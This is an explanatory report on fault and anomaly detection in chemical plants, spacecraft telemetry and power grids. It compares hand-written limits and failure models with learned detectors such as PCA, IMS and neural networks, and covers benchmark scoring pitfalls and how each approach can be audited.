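Suppose a tank's pressure and temperature have a correlation of 0.9 and the engineer keeps one component, which weights both variables equally and has a variance of 1.9. If both readings are three standard deviations above average, *t₁* is 4.24, T-squared is 18/1.9 = 9.5 and SPE is zero. The readings have kept their usual relationship, but both are unusually high. If the pressure is 1.5 standard deviations above average and the temperature 1.5 below, T-squared is zero and SPE is 4.5. With normally distributed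 data, limits that pass 99 per cent of normal readings would be about 6.6 for T-squared and 0.7 for SPE. The first pair of readings exceeds the T-squared limit, and the second exceeds the SPE limit even though neither of its values is unusual by itself.

In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) built such a monitor for a simulated acetone plant. Its 42 inputs are 34 measurements and the outputs of eight controllers. The controller outputs matter because a controller can hide a problem by compensating for it. In one test, the cooling water warmed by 3°C, but the pressure in the distillation column changed by only 0.011 bar because the controller opened the cooling valve from about 60 to 69 per cent.

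They trained the model on 3,040 samples, equivalent to about 25 hours of normal operation, and kept 23 components. Statistical theory gave 99 per cent limits of 42.1 for T-squared and 4.78 for SPE. The training data included disturbances and did not quite fit the theory's assumptions, so they raised the limits to 67.9 and 5.07, the levels that 99 per cent of the training samples stayed below. At two samples a minute, about 29 normal samples a day would still exceed each limit, so the monitor confirms a fault only after three consecutive samples over a limit.

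Engineers can also calculate how much each measurement contributed to a high score. MacGregor and Kourti simulated a polyethylene reactor in which deposits built up in the second section, and monitored it with partial least squares, a relative of PCA that also uses data on product quality. The largest contributions to SPE came from the temperature of the mixture leaving that section and the temperature of its coolant. These suggested poor heat transfer, which narrowed the search for the cause but did not prove what it was.

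PCA models variables as linearly related, but some relationships are curved. The pressure drop along a pipe, for instance, rises roughly with the square of the flow, so a straight line fits it badly over a wide range. *High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning* (2025) reports a test on the Tennessee Eastman process, a benchmark simulation of a chemical plant. The test concentrated on two faults that specialists regard as undetectable. PCA detected none of the simulated faults, unlike the methods that allow for curved relationships.

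### Networks that reconstruct or forecast

PCA rebuilds each reading from a few numbers and treats a large error as a warning. An autoencoder does the same with a neural network, which can model curved relationships. In the usual design, the network passes the inputs through a narrow middle layer and reconstructs them at the output. Training adjusts the network until it reproduces normal data with little error. A fault that breaks the usual relationships should produce a larger error, because the network was trained only on normal data.

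EUMETSAT's autoencoder uses the average absolute error as its score. Trollope and colleagues describe a typical threshold that treats 99.7 per cent of the training data as regular and 0.3 per cent as novel. A Sentinel-3 satellite routinely reports 46,000 parameters and completes about 14 orbits a day. If the team ran the detector on every parameter once per orbit, a 0.3 per cent rate would produce about 2,000 flags a day from normal data. The method also has trouble with readings that switch between a few fixed values, and engineers may have to add artificial noise to them before training.

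A forecasting model predicts the next reading from recent ones and scores the difference between the prediction and the actual reading. Suppose a furnace normally warms by 2°C a minute during start-up and the last three readings are 100, 102 and 104°C. The model predicts 106°C. If the next reading is 104°C again, the error is 2°C, although a detector that checked each temperature on its own would not flag 104°C. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (2025) recommends monitoring these errors when successive readings depend on each other, as they do in most physical systems. The model can still miss a slow fault. If a leak lowers the pressure slightly every minute, each forecast starts from a pressure that is already too low, so the error stays small.

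### What people still choose

With each of these methods, people make choices that decide what the detector can find.

| Method | Variables and weights | Training period | Settings behind an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMS | Sensors, rates of change, and a weight for each | Normal operation, with outliers removed | Size and growth of boxes; distance threshold |
| Nearest neighbours | Sensors or summary statistics, and their scaling | Normal readings kept for comparison | Number of neighbours; distance threshold |
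| PCA | Measurements, controller outputs and their scaling | Periods of good performance | Number of components; limits on T-squared and SPE |
| Networks | Inputs, their scaling and, for forecasts, the length of history | Normal operation | Size of the network; error threshold |

A test on a Shuttle hydrogen leak shows how the choice of variables affects detection. Spirkovska and colleagues trained IMS on a single normal fuelling, first with seven variables that included two leak detectors. They then removed the leak detectors and a valve indicator, leaving two pressures and two temperatures. IMS still flagged the leak, but later and less strongly.

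The weights given to variables can matter just as much. A valve indicator has only two values, so after scaling, every opening of the valve counts as a change of 100 per cent and outweighs changes in the other variables. Spirkovska and colleagues recommend giving such an indicator a weight of 0.0001.

Choosing the training period means deciding what counts as normal. For the gyroscope monitors now on the flight controllers' console, Iverson collected seven to ten months of data and used Orca to find outliers, which the team removed before training IMS. Most of the outliers came from corrupted data or minor anomalies. But if engineers delete a rare, harmless event from the training data, it will look new to the detector when it happens again.

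The simplest way to set a threshold is to take a multiple of the standard deviation of scores on normal data. For Ares I-X, Iverson and colleagues instead plotted the share of faults detected against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. Engineers can use this curve to choose a threshold that meets a stated requirement, but plotting it requires examples of faults, so the team had to insert simulated ones into old Shuttle data. They also counted each moment, rather than each flight, as an example. Thousands of moments from one simulated fault give a smooth curve, but they only show how well the detector finds that fault.

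Engineers should also set the threshold on data the model did not train on, because a model usually fits its training data better than new data. *Statistical Process Monitoring based on Functional Data Analysis* (2025) uses a separate tuning set for this. It also divides the allowed false-alarm rate equally between T-squared and SPE, so an overall rate of 1 per cent leaves 0.5 per cent for each.

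### When normal changes

Changes of operating mode are as hard to handle with learned detectors as with written limits. For the Shuttle's hydrogen system, NASA divided fuelling into up to eight phases and trained separate IMS models for each phase and subsystem, 40 in all. Other software identified the current phase and switched models.

Even a change that operators make on purpose can look like a fault to a learned detector. In January 2007, a bubble of ammonia gas formed in the space station's cooling system. Iverson later ran IMS on the archived data, after training it on 185 days of normal operation. Its score first rose near the end of 2 January, a week before controllers noticed the symptoms. But it also jumped on 6 January, when controllers commanded new temperature settings.

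EUMETSAT's software avoids many needless alerts by accounting for planned operations. When an instrument on Sentinel-3 goes into standby, its temperature changes and stays unusual for some time after its reported mode returns to normal. The software therefore takes the start and end times of each operation from the controllers' schedule and ignores the affected readings in between. However, it would also miss a real fault in those readings during that window.

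Drift is harder to handle because it has no end time. A satellite's reflective surfaces age and its temperatures slowly rise, so data from later years may lie entirely outside the training range. In one test by Trollope and colleagues, the nearest-neighbour detector flagged all 5,198 orbits of temperature data as outliers. When the team estimated the effect of ageing and subtracted it before comparing the data, the number fell to 461, or 8.87 per cent.

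A more detailed version adds the seasons and the 11-year solar cycle:

expected temperature = ageing curve + yearly wave + solar-cycle wave + constant.

Trained on data from 2017 and tested on data from early 2024, the detector gave its most severe rating to all 1,290 orbits without this correction and to only one with it. Engineers confirmed that one as a true detection. The correction relied on engineers' knowledge of ageing and the Sun, which one year of training data could not have supplied.

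Engineers can instead retrain the detector on recent data. NASA does this for the station's cooling system when new modules or equipment change how the system runs. Automatic retraining is riskier because data from a slowly developing fault can enter the training set, and the detector may then treat the fault as normal. Checking the data by hand each time adds work, and engineers can still mistake a fault for ageing. Old data can also make outdated behaviour look normal. Sentinel-3A behaved in ways during its first years that are no longer normal, and the team left those periods out of the training data so that the detector would flag the behaviour if it returned.

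### From detecting to acting

All the detectors described so far produce a score, and a person or a written rule determines what to do with it. A learned policy can also choose the action. Researchers have studied such policies for emergency control of power grids, using reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm improves by trial and error.

Suppose a short circuit leaves part of a grid with dangerously low voltage. A written scheme might disconnect a fixed share of customers if the voltage stays below a limit for a set time. A learned policy would read voltages across the area several times a second and choose how much demand to disconnect at each substation. To train it, engineers run thousands of simulated emergencies and score each outcome, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to improve the score.

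People still choose the penalties used to train the policy. If they set a penalty of 1 point for each megawatt disconnected and 10,000 points for a collapse, then disconnecting 100 megawatts is worthwhile when it removes a 2 per cent risk of collapse, because it adds 100 points and avoids an expected 200. It is not worthwhile for a 0.5 per cent risk, because it then avoids an expected 50. The voltage at which the policy acts follows from the penalties, the simulator and the emergencies in the training set, rather than being set directly by an engineer.

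As of late 2026, learned emergency control is still mainly studied in simulation. ERCOT's machine learning for dispatchers, for instance, is only advisory. Engineers set the conditions that trigger remedial action schemes in advance, but a learned policy has no list of such conditions for them to review.

Learned policies for chemical plants face similar obstacles. Vyas and Mercangöz let language models choose corrective actions on a simulated plant, but they paused the simulation while each model decided, and a real plant would have kept changing during that time.

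Grid companies could first use a learned policy as an adviser. Dispatchers would have time to check its recommendations for slow problems. A policy meant for emergencies as fast as the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal would have to act without approval, and dispatchers would have almost no time to correct a wrong action.

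## Which approach catches more faults?

NASA engineers ran both kinds of monitor side by side on the Ares I-X test rocket before it flew in October 2009, so their prototype allows an unusually direct comparison. The prototype monitored the hydraulics that steer the nozzle of the rocket's first stage and the ground equipment that supplies hydraulic pressure for testing them.

Schwabacher and colleagues built the hand-written system from two tools. The first, a set of rules and some ordinary code, identified which test was under way and turned readings into passes and failures, mostly by comparing a reading with a threshold. The second, a failure model, traced the failed tests back to the components that could have caused them and labelled each component good, suspect or bad. The engineers based the model on the vehicle's failure modes and effects analysis, schematics and manuals. It covered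 655 components, 893 failure modes and 263 tests. The learned detector was IMS, which draws boxes around normal readings and contains no description of any failure.

The team inserted simulated faults into recordings from the Shuttle, whose hydraulics were almost identical to the rocket's. The faults were a hydrazine fuel leak, an overheating hydraulic pump, a hydraulic fluid leak and a stuck actuator.

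The first runs exposed bugs in the rules. Some were coding errors, and others were assumptions about how technicians tested the hydraulics that were wrong for some of the seven Shuttle flights. After the team fixed these bugs, the rules and the model caught every simulated fault on all seven flights without a false alarm. But the team had used those same flights to correct the rules, so this result does not show how well the monitor would work on other flights.

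The team scored IMS differently, by the area under the curve that plots faults detected against false alarms. This area is the probability that a random reading from a fault gets a higher anomaly score than a random normal reading. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. IMS scored 0.869 on data from the assembly building and 0.999 on data from the launch pad. In the building, the fuel leak raised the anomaly score by little more than its normal variation, so no threshold could catch all the simulated faults without false alarms. The team also chose the size of IMS's boxes to maximise this area on the simulated faults, which helped its scores.

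Detection times allow a fairer comparison than IMS's area of 0.869, which does not mean that IMS caught 87 per cent of the faults and can't be compared with the rules' perfect record. Martin, Schwabacher and Matthews, in *Data-Driven Anomaly Detection Performance for the Ares I-X Ground Diagnostic Prototype*, list these times for 21 trials in which both monitors found the fault. IMS detected it earlier than the rules in two trials, at the same time in six and later in 13. The six ties are little help in comparing the monitors, because the team simulated that fault by flipping a single on-off value, which both detected at once. IMS detected the overheating pump 0.3 to 2.4 minutes later than the rules every time. Results varied most for the fuel leak. The table shows how many minutes each monitor took to detect it in recordings from three Shuttle flights.

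| Fuel leak | Monitor | STS-107 | STS-112 | STS-120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial 1 | Rules and model | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| | IMS | 8.8 | 217.4 | 0.9 |
| Trial 2 | Rules and model | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| | IMS | 19.5 | 3.3 | 8.7 |
| Trial 3 | Rules and model | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| | IMS | 13.5 | 222.1 | 3.5 |

The rules took the same time to detect the fault on every flight because they triggered when the tank pressure crossed a threshold. IMS compares all its measurements at once, so its score also depended on what else the vehicle was doing, and its delay ranged from one minute to more than three hours. An engineer can check the rules' delay against the time to criticality in advance, but this is hard to do for IMS because its delay varies so much.

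The stuck actuator was even harder for IMS to detect. Martin and colleagues had to remove almost every measurement, estimate the commanded position from the electric current, and give IMS only the difference between the estimated commanded position and the actual position. If they added any other measurement, IMS missed the fault. By then the engineers had worked out the right check themselves, and a simple threshold on the difference would have worked about as well.

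### False alarms on a new vehicle

Both monitors raised false alarms when they moved from Shuttle recordings to the real rocket. The engineers' rules assumed Shuttle procedures, but the technicians ran some tests in a different order, so the rules identified the wrong operating mode and applied the wrong checks. IMS, trained on Shuttle data, flagged three periods in the assembly building, including the test with unpinned actuators, which had no counterpart in that data. The rocket had no faults in the monitored equipment, so the live trial could measure only false alarms.

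Handling operating modes also accounted for much of the cost of the hand-written system. The vehicle did not transmit enough information about which test was running, so Schwabacher and colleagues wrote complex rules to infer it from sensor readings and commands, work they describe as very labour intensive. The supporting code, which included these rules, the pass-or-fail checks and the data interfaces, cost about as much as the failure models. If the software inferred the wrong mode, it was unlikely to recover, and someone had to stop it, set the mode by hand and restart it.

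Inferring the mode from readings can also hide a fault. If the software records that a technician has closed a valve whenever the pressure downstream falls, it will do the same when a leak lowers that pressure. It then misses the leak and may raise false alarms because it checks other readings against the wrong expected values. The team could not infer some test events at all, so it dropped the failure modes that depended on them and did not count them in the 893.

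IMS needed less modelling, but the team still had to choose which measurements to use. They started with 137, removed 35 that caused false alarms, and ended with the 33 that the Shuttle and Ares I-X had in common. Each removal led to fewer alarms but also narrowed the range of unforeseen faults the detector could find.

In their presentation of the project, Schwabacher and colleagues recommend failure models for failures that engineers understand well and learned detectors for unknown ones. Their results support the advice about well-understood failures better than the advice about unknown ones. IMS did worse on the known faults, but nobody could simulate an unknown fault, and none occurred.

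### Satellite benchmarks

Benchmarks built from real telemetry don't rely on simulated faults. In *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry*, Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues (2024) released data from three missions and used two of them for the benchmark. Spacecraft engineers and machine-learning specialists labelled the events. Mission 1 covers 14 years and has 118 anomalies. Mission 2 covers three and a half years and has 31 anomalies and 613 "rare nominal events", unusual but expected changes such as commanded manoeuvres and resets.

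The benchmark's main score, F0.5, combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) but gives precision more weight, because false alarms use up engineers' time:

F0.5 = 1.25 × *P* × *R* / (0.25 × *P* + *R*).

On six selected channels from Mission 1, the best method had a precision of 0.999 and a recall of 0.424, for an F0.5 score of 0.786. Swapping the two figures would lower the score to 0.48, because F0.5 gives more weight to precision than to recall.

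Results were far worse on the full set of channels, because every extra channel is another source of false detections. On Mission 1, the best method was Telemanom, a neural network that forecasts readings, with its weaker detections discarded. It found 87 per cent of events, but its precision was only 5 per cent. On Mission 2, the best method was a fixed limit that flags readings more than five standard deviations from a channel's average. It beat the neural networks, finding 97 per cent of events with a precision of 20 per cent.

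Two studies report higher scores. In *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection*, Nguyen, Rozenberg and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on labelled events. In *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding*, Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) used no labels and retrained their detector every month on the previous month's data. The table gives F0.5 scores on the full set of channels. The studies split and scored the data differently, so small differences between their scores mean little.

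| Method | Study | Mission 1 | Mission 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-standard-deviation limit | Kotowski and colleagues | 0.003 | 0.241 |
| Telemanom, weaker detections removed | Kotowski and colleagues | 0.061 | 0.071 |
| Graph attention network, trained on labels | Nguyen and colleagues | 0.781 | 0.172 |
| Convolutional network, trained on labels | Nguyen and colleagues | 0.597 | 0.279 |
| Monthly retraining without labels | Alcarria and colleagues | 0.700 | 0.698 |

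In one study, the graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each related channel, was the best of five methods on Mission 1 but the worst of the three neural networks on Mission 2. A method's good result on one spacecraft is therefore weak evidence that it will work well on another.

Monthly retraining gave the steadiest scores, but on Mission 2 the detector flagged about a fifth of all normal readings, or nearly five hours' worth a day. Alcarria and colleagues also used a different type of model for each mission, which they chose by analyzing the complete data, including months they later tested on. They suggest a new mission could start with generic detectors and choose a model once it had collected enough data.

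A high score on this benchmark may also be weak evidence that a detector finds faults. Kotowski and colleagues count rare nominal events as correct detections in their main results, because none of their algorithms can distinguish them from anomalies. Mission 2 has about 20 such events for every anomaly, so a detector could score well by flagging manoeuvres that the controllers had commanded. When the researchers scored anomalies alone, no algorithm accurately identified the nine in the Mission 2 test.

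A public competition on Mission 1 used the same rule. *A Hierarchical Ensemble Pipeline for Anomaly Detection in ESA Satellite Telemetry* (Allegrini and Pompei, 2026) describes an entry that searched for short patterns taken from labelled anomalies. It came first with 0.931 on the part of the test data whose scores entrants could see during the competition, and third with 0.853 on the part kept hidden until the end. A simpler version would have scored lower on the visible part but 0.900 on the hidden part. Entrants who choose the version with the best visible score are partly choosing one that happened to fit that part of the data.

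Data from OPS-SAT, a small ESA satellite that re-entered the atmosphere in May 2024, provide a cleaner but easier test. *The OPS-SAT benchmark for detecting anomalies in satellite telemetry* (Ruszczak, Kotowski and colleagues, 2024) compared 30 algorithms on short segments of telemetry from nine channels. The test set has 113 anomalous segments and 416 normal ones. The best network trained on labelled anomalies caught 105 of the 113 and raised four false alarms. The best method without labels caught 65 and raised one false alarm.

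Labels helped a great deal here, but the test conditions favoured methods that used them. The satellite's engineers had picked the segments they found most "interesting", and Ruszczak and colleagues divided these at random into training and test sets, so the test anomalies were likely to resemble the training ones. One segment in five was anomalous. If only one in a thousand were, the best network's precision would fall from 96 per cent to about 9 per cent, assuming the same recall and the same rate of false alarms on normal segments. Anomalies in the training data also put some methods without labels at a disadvantage, and one improved when the team trained it on normal segments alone.

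Neither benchmark compares learned detectors with the limits that the missions' engineers used. ESA's data don't include the channels' names or physical meanings, so nobody can write a rule such as "battery temperature must not rise while the charger is off". The five-standard-deviation limit has the form of a written limit, but its value comes from the data and no engineer has adjusted it for an operating mode. These results rank ways of learning from data and provide little evidence of how well a careful set of written procedures would have done.

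### Three faults that hardly show

Researchers have used the Tennessee Eastman simulation of a chemical plant since 1993 to compare fault detectors. It has 52 variables and 20 standard faults. Some faults, such as the loss of a feed, are easy to detect. Harder ones include a step change in the temperature of a feed (fault 3), random variation in the same temperature (fault 9), and a sticking valve in the condenser's cooling water (fault 15).

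*Deep Compression of Neural Networks for Fault Detection* (2021) explains that these three faults do not observably change the mean or variance of the data, and follows the common practice of leaving them out. Excluding them can raise a detector's average detection rate considerably. If a detector catches 95 per cent of cases for each of the other 17 faults and 5 per cent for each of these three, its average is 95 per cent without the three and about 82 per cent with them.

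Faults described as undetectable may be so only for the methods that researchers have tried. In *High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning*, a method that models curved relationships between variables did better than two other methods on fault 3, though only at the larger of the fault sizes tested. A better sensor could help more than a better algorithm. If the plant measured the cooling valve's actual position, engineers could compare it with the commanded position, as the NASA team did for the stuck actuator, and a sticking valve would no longer be hard to find.

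Even a detector trained only on normal data can benefit from knowledge of the test faults. In *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning*, Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues (2026) trained a network on fault-free runs of the plant, but they first compared normal runs with faulty ones to reduce its inputs from 52 variables to 35. They dropped variables, including compressor work, that did little to distinguish the 20 standard faults. The network would be less able to detect a new fault that showed up mainly in compressor work, and the benchmark has no such fault, so testing on it would not reveal this weakness.

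The proportion of faulty data is also unrealistically high. In the version of the data that Ammar Khodja and colleagues used, each faulty test run lasts 48 hours and the fault begins after eight hours. A program that always raised an alarm would be right five-sixths of the time on these runs.

### How a poor detector can get a good score

Some studies use point-adjusted scoring, in which a detector that flags any reading during a fault gets credit for every reading in that fault. This is reasonable because an operator needs only one alert to start investigating, but random guessing can score well.

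Suppose a recording has 10,000 readings, including one fault that lasts for 500, and a program flags 1 per cent of the readings at random. On average it flags five faulty readings and 95 normal ones, so its precision is 5 per cent and its recall is 1 per cent. The probability that at least one flag falls within the fault is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3 per cent. If one does, point adjustment counts all 500 faulty readings as detected. Recall then rises to 100 per cent and precision to about 500 / (500 + 95), or 84 per cent, even though the flags are random.

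ESA's benchmark counts events instead of readings, so the random program would have one correct detection and about 95 false ones, a precision of about 1 per cent. Counting events alone would give a high score to a program that raised one continuous alarm for the whole recording, because the alarm would overlap with every fault and there would be no separate false alarms. The benchmark therefore corrects the precision for the share of normal readings that the detector leaves unflagged. A continuous alarm leaves none unflagged, so it scores zero.

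Better scoring cannot make up for a poor set of test faults. Ruszczak and colleagues report a consensus that researchers should stop using two popular NASA telemetry datasets as benchmarks, partly because many of their anomalies are trivial and some labels are wrong. Also, if a detector finds a real anomaly that the engineers overlooked when labelling the data, the finding is counted as a false alarm. Kotowski and colleagues used detection algorithms to look for such gaps in their labels, but accept that some errors remain.

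With simulated faults, realism may matter less than the choice of fault. Martin and colleagues simulated the Ares I-X fuel leak both as a straight-line fall in pressure and with equations for the escaping liquid and gas. IMS did about equally well on both. But the team had picked the faults mainly to test the failure model. They wanted one fault that the model could trace to the vehicle, one to the ground equipment, and one that could have come from either. The written approach was bound to have an advantage because its model already contained the faults in the test.

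### Known and unforeseen faults

The evidence favours a written check when engineers can describe a fault and predict its effect on the readings. On Ares I-X, the written checks were usually faster, and their delays were predictable. A written check can also be available before the first failure. A classifier trained on labelled examples can do well too, as on OPS-SAT, but it needs many examples of faults, which well-maintained systems seldom produce.

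The claim that learned detectors catch unforeseen faults rests more on reasoning than on measured results. A detector that models normal behaviour can respond to a fault that nobody has described. IMS did so on archived data from Columbia and the space station's gyroscope, but only after investigators knew of both failures. ESA's Mission 2 was a harder test because the detectors had to separate nine anomalies from hundreds of harmless events, and none did so accurately. Many alerts from a detector installed to catch unforeseen faults are therefore likely to concern harmless but unfamiliar events, and operators will need enough staff to check them.

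Written procedures can also catch some unforeseen faults if they check for consequences instead of causes. For example, the pointing check on the Airbus satellites responded to cold air, which its designers had not considered. Such a check works only when the fault disturbs a quantity that someone set a limit for, and often only after the disturbance is large.

None of these tests used data from a power grid, so they don't show which approach would catch more faults there. In a fairer test for any sector, one team would write the procedures, another would train the detector, and a third would choose faults that neither had seen and insert them into new recordings that still included the planned changes of normal operation. ESA's benchmark already groups its events into classes, so researchers could run part of this test now by removing a whole class from the training data and checking whether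 a detector still detects those events.

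## Which approach can be audited?

Auditability has four separate parts: whether someone can read the criterion before the monitor goes into use, whether engineers can reconstruct a past decision, whether they can review and test a change before it takes effect, and whether a named person is responsible for the result. A monitor can do well on one and badly on another. For example, nobody can read a neural network's criterion from its weights, but with good records engineers can reproduce a past score exactly, which they can't do for a checklist that somebody carried out from memory.

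### Reading the criterion before use

Written procedures have their clearest advantage over learned detectors in auditing. An outsider who reads "battery temperature larger than 45°C, three readings in a row" can predict which recordings will trigger the check. If engineers kept the records from the hazard study and the alarm review, the outsider can also find out which danger the alarm is for, what response is expected and who approved the alarm.

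Operator-written procedures get harder to audit as rules accumulate, because rules that are each easy to read can interact in unexpected ways. Suppose one rule opens a tank's vent valve when the pressure is too high. Another closes the valve when gas flows through the vent line outside a scheduled venting, because that usually means a leak. Each rule makes sense on its own, but if the pressure rises unexpectedly, the pressure rule opens the valve, the leak rule closes it, and the tank never vents properly.

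Twenty rules that can each be active or inactive have 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. Model-checking software can search every combination in a small set of rules. Each extra rule doubles the number of combinations, so with large sets engineers often test only the ones they think likely. The NASA team found wrong assumptions in its Ares I-X rules only by running them on recordings. The Columbus close call also came from a combination of conditions that no console team was watching as a whole.

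Learned detectors vary in how much of them a person can read. IMS stores each box as a minimum and a maximum for each variable, which is a small set of limits. But the model of Columbia's left wing had 1,212 boxes with three variables each, or 7,272 limits, and no reviewer could judge whether such a list is right as a whole. The PCA model of the simulated acetone plant had 23 components with 42 weights each, or 966 numbers. Narayan and Martin's *Evaluating the Reliability of Explainable Machine Learning for Spacecraft Actuator Fault Detection* distinguishes models that people can interpret directly from those that need a separate explanation method. The weights of a linear classifier show how much each input counts, whereas those of a neural network mean little by themselves.

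An auditor can still review the choices engineers made in building a learned detector, such as which months the training data came from, which readings they removed and how they set the threshold. The auditor can also feed in prepared readings and see which ones raise an alert. This tests only the cases the auditor thought of, while a written limit specifies the outcome for every possible reading.

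### Reconstructing a past decision

To explain why a limit check raised an alert last month, an engineer needs the readings, limit, persistence count and operating mode from that time. The settings may have changed since. On Herschel, for example, controllers could edit the monitoring table from the ground. With a paper checklist, the engineer also has to rely on what the person using it wrote down.

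Engineers can replay an alert from either kind of software by loading the version that was running, feeding it the recorded readings and checking that it raises the same alert. They can then change one reading at a time. If a battery detector gave a score of 62 against a threshold of 60, and the score falls to 41 when they replace the charging current with a normal value, the alert depended on the current.

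Auditing a learned detector requires a longer record than auditing a written procedure. IMS can ignore a failed sensor, and EUMETSAT's software ignores readings affected by planned operations, so a replay without the list of failed sensors or that day's schedule could give a different result. *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack* (Dvorackova, 2026) describes the same difficulty for AI systems in general, whose behaviour depends on data, configurations and policies as well as on the model. Some AI models also give different outputs for the same input, but a fixed IMS or PCA model always gives the same reading the same score.

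The hard part of archiving is keeping the data, model and settings together so that someone can find the right combination years later. Storage is unlikely to be an obstacle. If EUMETSAT kept four summary values for each of Sentinel-3's 46,000 parameters on all 14 daily orbits, it would store about 2.6 million numbers a day, or roughly 7.5 gigabytes a year at eight bytes each.

An auditor can also recalculate how much each variable contributed to an IMS or PCA score, because the contributions come from the same arithmetic as the score. But the largest contribution doesn't always point to the cause, as the earlier tank example showed.

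### Reviewing and testing a change

If engineers raise a limit from 45 to 47°C, only readings between those values can change status, and a reviewer can see this without running anything. But a small edit can also change the order in which checks act. On the Airbus satellites, the interface unit's check had to act before the pitch and roll sensor's. Suppose the interface check had a persistence count of 5 and the sensor check had a count of 10. If an engineer raised the interface count to 12 to reduce false alarms, the sensor check would act first and reject a healthy spare sensor. A reviewer who saw only the edited line would miss this.

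Retraining a learned detector can have wider effects, depending on the method. When engineers add readings to a nearest-neighbour detector and leave its other settings alone, scores can only fall or stay the same, because extra readings can't increase the distance to the nearest neighbours. A reviewer therefore only has to look for alerts that have disappeared. Retraining a PCA model changes the averages, the scaling and the components, so any score can rise or fall. Retraining a neural network can also shift any score either way.

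Engineers can audit an update by running the old and new versions on the same archive and examining every alert that differs. If the new version drops 40 alerts and adds 55, they have 95 cases to review, even if the archive holds a million readings. The archive may contain few real faults, so they should also insert simulated ones and check that the new version still finds them.

Reviewing each new version of a detector is a lot of work if the detector is retrained often. The one that Alcarria and colleagues retrained every month would need 12 reviews a year. A company could instead approve the retraining procedure once, along with tests that each new version must pass before it replaces the old one. The auditor would then check the tests rather than each model, and could miss a fault that the tests didn't cover.

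### Who is responsible?

Written procedures usually have a named approver, but the name helps an auditor only if the record survives. At older process plants, it is often unclear why an alarm exists.

Responsibility for a learned detector tends to be spread across several people. One engineer may choose the training months, another may delete outliers and a third may set the threshold. Each choice affects what the detector flags, but none of them looks like approving a limit. A company can solve this by making one person sign for each version, together with its data, settings and test results.

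Auditing a learned detector is harder when it comes from a vendor. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from Idaho National Laboratory, reports that smaller US utilities often buy AI products and lack the negotiating power to have them changed, and that some suppliers may not exist in the long term. Piernot's *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* describes a similar problem in the EU, where the organisation that must explain an automated hiring or credit decision often doesn't hold the evidence. A utility can avoid part of this problem if its contract gives it copies of the logs and of each model version.

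### How reliable are explanations added afterwards?

When people can't read a model, they can use another program to estimate which inputs led to an alert. LIME and SHAP are two widely used methods for this.

LIME makes many altered copies of the readings behind one alert and runs the detector on each. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that are close to the original. The inputs with the largest coefficients are the explanation.

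SHAP uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payout among players according to what each adds to every possible group. Suppose a model estimates the chance of a fault from the torque commanded from a reaction wheel (a spinning wheel that turns a spacecraft) and the torque the wheel delivered. The estimate is 10 per cent with neither input, 20 per cent with the command alone, 30 per cent with the delivered torque alone, and 90 per cent with both. The command adds 10 points if it comes first and 60 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 35. The delivered torque adds 20 or 70, which gives 45. The two values add up to the full rise of 80 points.

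Narayan and Martin, of the University of Maryland, tested both methods on simulated spacecraft faults, where they knew the correct explanation. In each run, a thruster or reaction wheel on one axis delivered only part of the force or torque that the controller commanded. They trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on 15 runs and then used it to look for the fault in another. The correct explanation was the commanded and delivered values on the faulty axis, two inputs for a wheel and three for a thruster.

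The main test was a spacecraft rendezvous, with 1,000 faulty runs for each set of starting conditions. The table shows how often each method ranked at least one correct input first or in the top three.

| Starting conditions | Ranking of a right input | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same in every run | First | 36% | 49% |
| The same in every run | Top three | 73% | 82% |
| Different in every run | First | 27% | 32% |
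| Different in every run | Top three | 60% | 64% |

The top-three figures are less impressive than they look, because a random ranking would often score well too. The number of inputs varied between runs, but with 12, for example, a random ranking would put at least one of two right inputs in the top three 45 per cent of the time, and at least one of three right inputs 62 per cent. With varied starting conditions, which are closer to real operation, the explanations may have been little better than chance.

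Both methods did best on the easier rendezvous faults. With the same start in every run, SHAP's average similarity to the right explanation, where 1 is a perfect match, fell from 0.81 on easy runs to 0.72 on hard ones, and LIME's fell from 0.73 to 0.52. With varied starts, SHAP's fell from 0.70 to 0.50 and LIME's from 0.63 to 0.48. Narayan and Martin conclude that the explanations are accurate for severe faults and get worse as faults become more subtle. However, a run counted as hard only if the fault was mild, began late and came with at least ten inputs, so these figures don't separate the effect of a mild fault from the effects of the other two conditions.

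The random forest also did worse on hard runs. Its F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally, fell from 0.83 to 0.56 with the same start and from 0.48 to 0.23 with varied starts. Explanations therefore tended to be least reliable where the detector was weak. The study explained only correct detections, so it provides no evidence about explanations of false alarms or misses, the cases an auditor is most likely to ask about.

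An explanation can also point to the right axis without identifying the broken part. When only the faulty component counted as a right answer, and the command sent to it did not, SHAP's average similarity fell from 0.71 to 0.54 and LIME's from 0.67 to 0.48.

For these reasons, an explanation from LIME or SHAP is better treated as a lead for an engineer to check than as a record of why an alert occurred. A commentary in Utility Dive on AI tools for a US grid security standard recommends asking vendors how their systems document each determination in real time. It warns that reconstructing explanations after auditors arrive could be worse than admitting none exist.

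### What standards and laws require

Functional-safety standards apply when a monitor is part of the equipment that brings a plant to a safe state. The general international standard, IEC 61508, defines four safety integrity levels. For equipment that rarely has to act, level 1 means failing between one time in 10 and one time in 100 when needed, and each further level is ten times stricter. Engineers must analyse the effects of a software change before making it, then repeat the affected tests. The 2010 edition advises against using AI for fault correction at levels 2 to 4. A team can still do so but has to justify it.

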